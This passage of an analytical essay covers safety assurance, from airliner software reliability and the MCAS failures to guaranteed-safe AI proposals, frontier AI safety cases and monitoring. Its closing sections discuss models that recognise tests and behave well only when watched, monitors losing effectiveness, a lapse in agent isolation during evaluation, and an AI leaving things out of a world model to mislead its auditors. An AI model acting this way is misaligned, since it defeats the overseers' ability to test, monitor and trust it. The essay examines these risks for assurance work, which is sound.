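A simulator session with a false sensor reading and all the alerts it triggers might well have exposed the problem, by testing one particular premise. It is much harder to show by testing alone, without any argument about the design, that an aircraft's software is safe enough.

A system that fails once in a billion hours on average would take about 114,000 years to fail if a single copy ran day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sets a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. It calculates that testing would take about 1.1 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then the testers would expect to see only one failure, too few for a reliable estimate.

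Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what a run without failures should lead people to believe. For someone with no prior opinion about the software, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours without failure first. Even at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems, so the target is not absurd.

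Repairing faults as they appear does not close the gap. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers need another long run to be confident that it has not.

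Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent errors would explain, the same problem that arose with Lean's proof checkers.

Faster computers can shorten testing for some systems by skipping the wait between inputs. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that handles one input a month could be tested to the required reliability in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so there is little waiting to skip. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the main doubt is then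 about the testing equipment, including whatever decides if each answer was right. The simulated tests are therefore another external layer that needs validating.

Engineers can also design the larger system so that it doesn't depend on such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines from around 1993, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The MAX relied on its pilots as the separate safeguard against MCAS.

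### Adding flights to an argument

Argument and experience can each supply what the other lacks. Rushby takes a formula for combining them from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Let p be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, judged from the argument and the checks behind it. Let q be the chance that it fails on any one demand if it does have such a fault. A demand is an occasion when the software has to work, which here can be a whole flight. Fault-free software survives every demand, while faulty software survives each one with probability 1 − q. If the demands are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

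p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

This has the same structure as the sum that Ord and colleagues used for the collider. The first term does not shrink as n grows. If q is one in 10,000, the chances of survival with and without an argument are:

| Flights (n) | No confidence in the argument (p = 0) | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0.937 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.900 |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 0.900 |

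For long periods, nearly all the confidence comes from p. But Strigini and Povyakalo point out that the public would hardly accept a 10 per cent chance of a fault that brought down one flight in 100, so certifiers also need evidence that q is small, which flights without failures can provide.

After r flights without a failure, the chance of surviving m more is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ]

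Nobody knows q, but Strigini and Povyakalo proved that one can use the worst possible value. That value is intermediate, because a large q would almost certainly have exposed the fault in the first r flights, and with a tiny q the next m flights would probably be safe anyway. With p = 0.9, 1,000 past flights and 9,000 to come, the worst q is about one in 3,800, and the formula gives 0.907/0.977, or about 0.93. If the number of flights to come equals the number already flown, the result is about 0.97.

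Rushby summarises the finding as showing that, when p is above 0.9 and the software has already survived more than n/10 demands, its chance of surviving n demands is well above p. "Well above" slightly overstates the result at the edge of that range, where the calculation gives 0.93 against a floor of 0.90.

A type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more, and Rushby and colleagues estimate that flight tests before certification provide only about 1,000. They argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, these early passenger flights add to the evidence and support confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. Rushby and colleagues consider this the first scientific explanation of why airliner certification works.

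A single failure reverses the process. If a design fault caused it, the probability that the software is fault-free drops to zero, and a pessimist has to assume that q is high. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because engineers normally respond to such a failure by withdrawing the product until they have fixed the fault or shown that the remaining risk is acceptably low. After the first MAX crash, pilots received a bulletin, but airlines kept flying the aircraft with MCAS unchanged, which relied on the same assumption about pilots that had just failed.

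### What the formula takes for granted

The formula requires "fault-free" to mean free of anything that could cause a dangerous failure in use. DO-178C supports a narrower claim, that the code meets its requirements. Someone could have been 99.9 per cent sure of this for MCAS, put p = 0.999 into the formula and got a reassuring number for an unsafe aircraft. To use the formula properly, one has to lower p to allow for wrong requirements, including wrong assumptions about pilots.

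It is also unclear where a value such as 0.9 would come from. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method. If the method's first k products all succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (k + 1)/(k + 2), so nine successes in a row give 10/11, just over 0.9. But even a long record without failures does not prove that those nine products had no faults, and the tenth may differ from them in some important way. In 2014 Rushby and colleagues were still proposing to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a relevant flaw. A safety case that is indefeasible in Rushby's sense might justify a high p, but the criterion does not supply a number.

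Arguments from experience depend most on the assumption that future demands will resemble past ones. Strigini and Povyakalo require the earlier operation to have taken place "in the same conditions" as the operation they want to predict. This is an environment assumption about weather, maintenance, sensors and pilots. More flights can show that conditions have stayed similar so far, but we need another reason to conclude that they will stay similar, such as knowledge of how sensors fail or how airlines train their crews.

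Counting flights would have hidden the problem with MCAS, because a flight with two good sensors reveals almost nothing about what happens when one of them reads 20 degrees too high. Of the three flights with a false reading that the investigators describe, two crashed. If the demand is "a flight", q looks tiny, but if it is "a flight with a false high reading", these three cases suggest that q was very large. Someone has to recognise which demands matter before calculating q, and Boeing's hazard assessment had not identified this one.

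Experience with older aircraft had the same limitation. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker went off, and 29 of them were on models without MCAS. The other was the Lion Air flight from Denpasar, whose captain left the stick shaker out of his report.

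## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs that rest on a model of the world

Boeing tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator that left out the other alerts a faulty sensor would have set off. Someone modelling a general-purpose AI system could leave out far more, because people can use it for almost anything and each new version has no operating record. Even so, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should have to provide something close to proof that the most dangerous AI systems are safe. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Max Tegmark, who helped find the error in the safety argument for RHIC.

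### What the proposal requires

A "guaranteed safe" system comes with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. It may produce a proof that harm never happens there, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

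In Zave and Jackson's notation, the world model is W and the AI system's behaviour is S. The safety specification corresponds to R, the requirements, despite its name, because it describes outcomes in the world. Without W, people could prove only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, but whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on what happens afterwards.

The definition also requires the specification to reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the danger. This is a harder task than the one the engineers at Thule faced, who had to list only what reflects radar and still missed the moon.

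Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that is learned from data and that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. That could work for "this program never prints its password", but hardly for "nobody gets hurt".

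The AI system can remain a black box. It proposes an action along with a proof, and a gatekeeper program allows the action only if the proof is valid. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the gatekeeper can reject anything that comes without a proof. A proof is easy to check even if it is very hard to find, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. This seems a little optimistic given the faults that people found in proof checkers in 2026, though those faults were repairable.

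### The case for it

Developers rely heavily on testing, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a trigger in a model, and testers would have almost no chance of finding it. Conditions can change after testing, too. If other motorists start driving more aggressively around a driverless car, its million miles without an incident become weaker evidence that it is safe.

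Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is better evidence for engineering models in general than for formal proof, because engineers also had to learn how real materials behave.

The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated plans only in a world that can be modelled accurately. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can read. They also argue that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This second argument seems right, and seL4's developers defend their list of assumptions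 in the same way.

Their remaining reply is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose that the chance of the world model being wrong is at most ε at each step. If someone has proved that a system is safe in the model for n steps, it should be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000, this is about 0.90 for 1,000 steps and 0.37 for 10,000. The formula is correct, but nobody knows how to find a value for ε, as with the chance of disaster given a flawed argument in the collider case. An error rate measured in ordinary use would also be too low if somebody were searching for situations in which the model is wrong.

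Two of their practical suggestions help here. Operators can approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before extending its use, which keeps n small. They can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch the system off when the predictions are wrong. A driverless car can't simply switch off in traffic, so it would need a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe stop.

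### What people have built since

Dalrymple went on to direct a programme based on these ideas at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme's original aims were to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

Both aims have changed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled a competition to fund specialised AI for the project because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, would soon have many of the required abilities. Ammann writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, in *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely,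 so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The programme has also moved away from physical systems. It originally planned applications to physical equipment under computer control, among others, but now focuses mainly on cybersecurity, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA gave urgency and faster feedback as its reasons, but the change also moves the programme to the area where W is easiest to get right, because a firewall's surroundings are mostly messages in known formats.

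Ammann's thesis is mostly a plan, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Some of the planned tools would extend proof to systems that contain neural networks, such as an AI controller for a power grid. Instead of analysing everything the controller might do, an AI system would search for a function V that assigns a number to each state of the grid, with

V(next state) < V(current state)

everywhere except at the stable state. Under some technical conditions, a V like this shows that the grid always settles down, much as a ball that keeps losing energy has to come to rest. Finding V may take enormous effort, but checking it is far cheaper. The result is about the equations for the grid, so somebody still has to find out whether the equations describe the actual cables.

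Work outside the programme has also come close to achieving one of the 2024 paper's examples. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted AI to translate programs from C into another language and prove that the translation behaved like the original. Two years later, AI agents produced lean-zip, but only tests, not a proof, show that it matches the original library.

So the verifier seems to be progressing fastest. Ammann concludes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme therefore also funds tools that would help people examine those assumptions, for example by showing them borderline cases. This is sensible, but its success depends on how much a small team can read when AI agents are writing the rest.

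### Dickson and the DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence in a file, so someone could misuse one to make a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues give a worked example in which an AI system examines each sequence and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. The specification covers pathogens, toxic chemicals and anything else that could damage health. The world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which is a large part of biology. Elsewhere they suggest a much more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

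Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, focused on its ambitious version. He argued that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about a particular body, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

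Dickson's standard is very demanding because he was attacking the idea of a guarantee. Biologists learn a lot about viruses by experiment and by comparing them with known ones, but these methods give only degrees of support. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded part of the point in a footnote, writing that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

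One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a broader claim than the paper made. The paper makes both the narrow claim and the broad one, although it presents some of its examples as distant ambitions. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, did not defend the broad version when he replied to Dickson. He agreed that AI could not yet tell whether an arbitrary sequence was harmful. He proposed a machine that makes only sequences digitally signed by an authority that has approved them, and that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with the machine.

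The argument for such a machine might look like this. (This is a reconstruction.)

| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The control program starts synthesis only after a valid signature check. | Proof |
| The machine code does what the source code says. | Proof or automatic comparison, as with seL4 |
| Nobody can forge a signature without the authority's key. | An unproved mathematical assumption |
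| Nobody has stolen the key. | Security practice |
| The tamper sensors detect every relevant kind of tampering. | A physical model and tests |
| The machine in the laboratory is the one that the proof describes. | Inspection |
| The authority approves only harmless sequences. | Expert judgement |

The design avoids simulating the human body by having a committee, rather than the proof, decide which sequences are safe. This is a real gain if the committee is competent, because a customer could no longer make smallpox just by buying a machine and loading a file. But the proofs show only that the machine makes nothing except approved sequences, which is a much weaker claim than that the machine is harmless. If the committee approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, every proof in the table would still be valid.

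Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a proof was about the machine in front of them. He thought this would require continual physical inspection, and that the problem was worse for a chatbot running on a company's remote computers. Ammann treats this as an open problem, writing that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it is about "the system in question, and not some other system".

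### How much narrow properties can cover

Another defender pointed out that a guarantee can set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than promise certainty. Dickson replied that even a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be far too high when people are trying to misuse the machine. At 1 per cent per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. He also thought that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would need almost as much modelling as one with nearly 100 per cent. This second claim is less convincing, because the signature design could provide a strong guarantee about a narrow property without any model of the body.

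A more serious difficulty is that some safety properties concern the rest of the world. A participant in the same discussion, who favoured verification, thought people could prove that a program behaves as they want. But proving that it never harms another system would require knowing how that system can fail. For example, a series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database.

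Omohundro suggested writing down the rules that engineers already use for safe bridges and having a program prove that each new design follows them. A critic answered that those rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. An AI system trying to make the bridge collapse could probably find a design that satisfied every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. He wanted proofs that cover every attack open to a class of adversaries, which someone has to specify.

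The two sides ended up closer than they had first appeared. Dickson accepted that verification is valuable for code and would help to make cars and drones safer. He gave the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, whose software engineers had checked for internal faults. By one analysis, however, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on such missions. Omohundro accepted that nobody can prevent all physical failures, and that for some time people will have to combine verified components in unverified ways. Dalrymple and colleagues had already called the technical problems serious and recommended using their approach alongside others.

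They still disagree about how much danger narrow properties such as signature checks can remove. Locks on synthesisers and data centres would make many attacks harder, but would do less to stop an AI system that found a route nobody had thought to lock.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that someone with a proof still has the problem of showing that the world model matches the world, so "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people worked directly on which threats worry them and why. Moving a problem can be worthwhile if it becomes easier to inspect, as it did with seL4's assembly and boot code, but a model of how millions of people will respond to a chatbot would not be easier to inspect. Listing threats directly also has a limit, because it depends on somebody thinking of the right ones.

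### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made them a research topic in 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine this work from the viewpoint of traditional safety engineering and find that it has adopted the term "safety case" more than the method.

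Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of frontier AI safety cases. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. Frontier AI cases mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. They worry that AI developers will produce "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

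They also find mistakes in how people construct the arguments. One published template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Another influential paper suggests reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Haddon-Cave had meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and according to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

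For AI, evidence from a system's whole life might include a decision to change the training so that a model learns less about chemical or biological weapons. It might also include a decision, before anyone builds the model, about whether its design would make its reasoning too hard to follow. Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for different stages of training, because the stages affect one another.

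This advice is good but harder to follow for AI than for engines. An engineer can usually explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, but nobody can yet say as confidently how a change in training affects a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. One open question that Feakins and colleagues quote from the field is how far current training methods encourage deception. Until researchers can answer it, a developer's account of careful training will still depend heavily on tests of the trained model.

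The specification is missing too. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a 2023 essay, compares language models with metal rods, which have testable load limits, and argues that calling a model safe means very little without a standard for what counts as failure. A commenter objected that a rod is equally strong whether or not a standard exists, and that the standard also has to be reasonable. Anyone who tries to define "reasonable" must either rely on common sense at some point or formalise everything.

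Assurance 2.0, which researchers applied to part of a frontier AI safety case in 2025, at least makes the remaining doubts explicit. But it assumes that the evidence came from a test the AI system could not influence.

### When the evidence depends on the system

Evidence about a wet runway, rust or the moonrise over Thule could be incomplete or misleading, but none of these changed in response to being tested or observed. A capable AI model, however, may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Dalrymple and colleagues gave this as a reason why tests alone would struggle to rule out a model that acts safely only during evaluation.

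Rushby's measure of evidence shows what this does to a clean test result. Suppose that a safe model always passes a certain test and an unsafe one passes 20 per cent of the time. A pass then scores

(1 − 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

which is fairly strong support for the claim that the model is safe. Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. It passes with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the score falls to 0.08/1.92, or about 0.04.

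Repeating the test helps much less than usual. If the results are independent, an ordinary unsafe model passes ten tests in a row about once in ten million tries, while the model that recognises most tests passes all ten 43 per cent of the time. If a model recognises every test, even a million passes are no evidence that it is safe. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real recognition rate by counting passes alone. The formula for combining an argument with past flights also fails here, because the model behaves differently in tests and in later use.

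One response is to monitor the system while people are using it. Developers often have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. It says that monitoring matters more because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected when it warned about the problem in May.

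Monitoring has some of the same difficulty as testing. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored. "Sometimes" is vague, and it does not show that most test results are misleading. But a safety case that relies on monitoring now needs evidence that the model behaves the same way without a monitor, which is hard to collect.

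The test environment is also part of the trusted base. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a period in July 2026 when AI agents were not isolated during an evaluation, although people had assumed they were. After an incident in its own testing, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of the tests. These safeguards, like the test environment they protect, are outside the formal system. There is little time to add them, and some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with each model than before.

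The best argument for the guaranteed-safe proposal is that a proof checker does not depend on the AI system behaving naturally, or even honestly. If an untrusted model designs a firewall and supplies an invalid proof, a sound checker will reject the proof, whatever the model's goals. Omohundro regards this as a way to get trustworthy components from untrusted AI systems.

This advantage lasts only while people control what the proof is about. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to help write the world model for complicated environments, and suggest it could also propose specifications. An AI that misleads its testers could also leave something out of the world model W, and the checker would still accept a valid proof about the resulting world. Dalrymple and colleagues would have human experts audit the world model and compare its predictions with events. A person can read the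 specification for the signed-sequence machine in a minute, but experts auditing an AI-written model of a national power grid would probably need help from another AI system, and they would want to know how that system behaves when nobody is checking its work.
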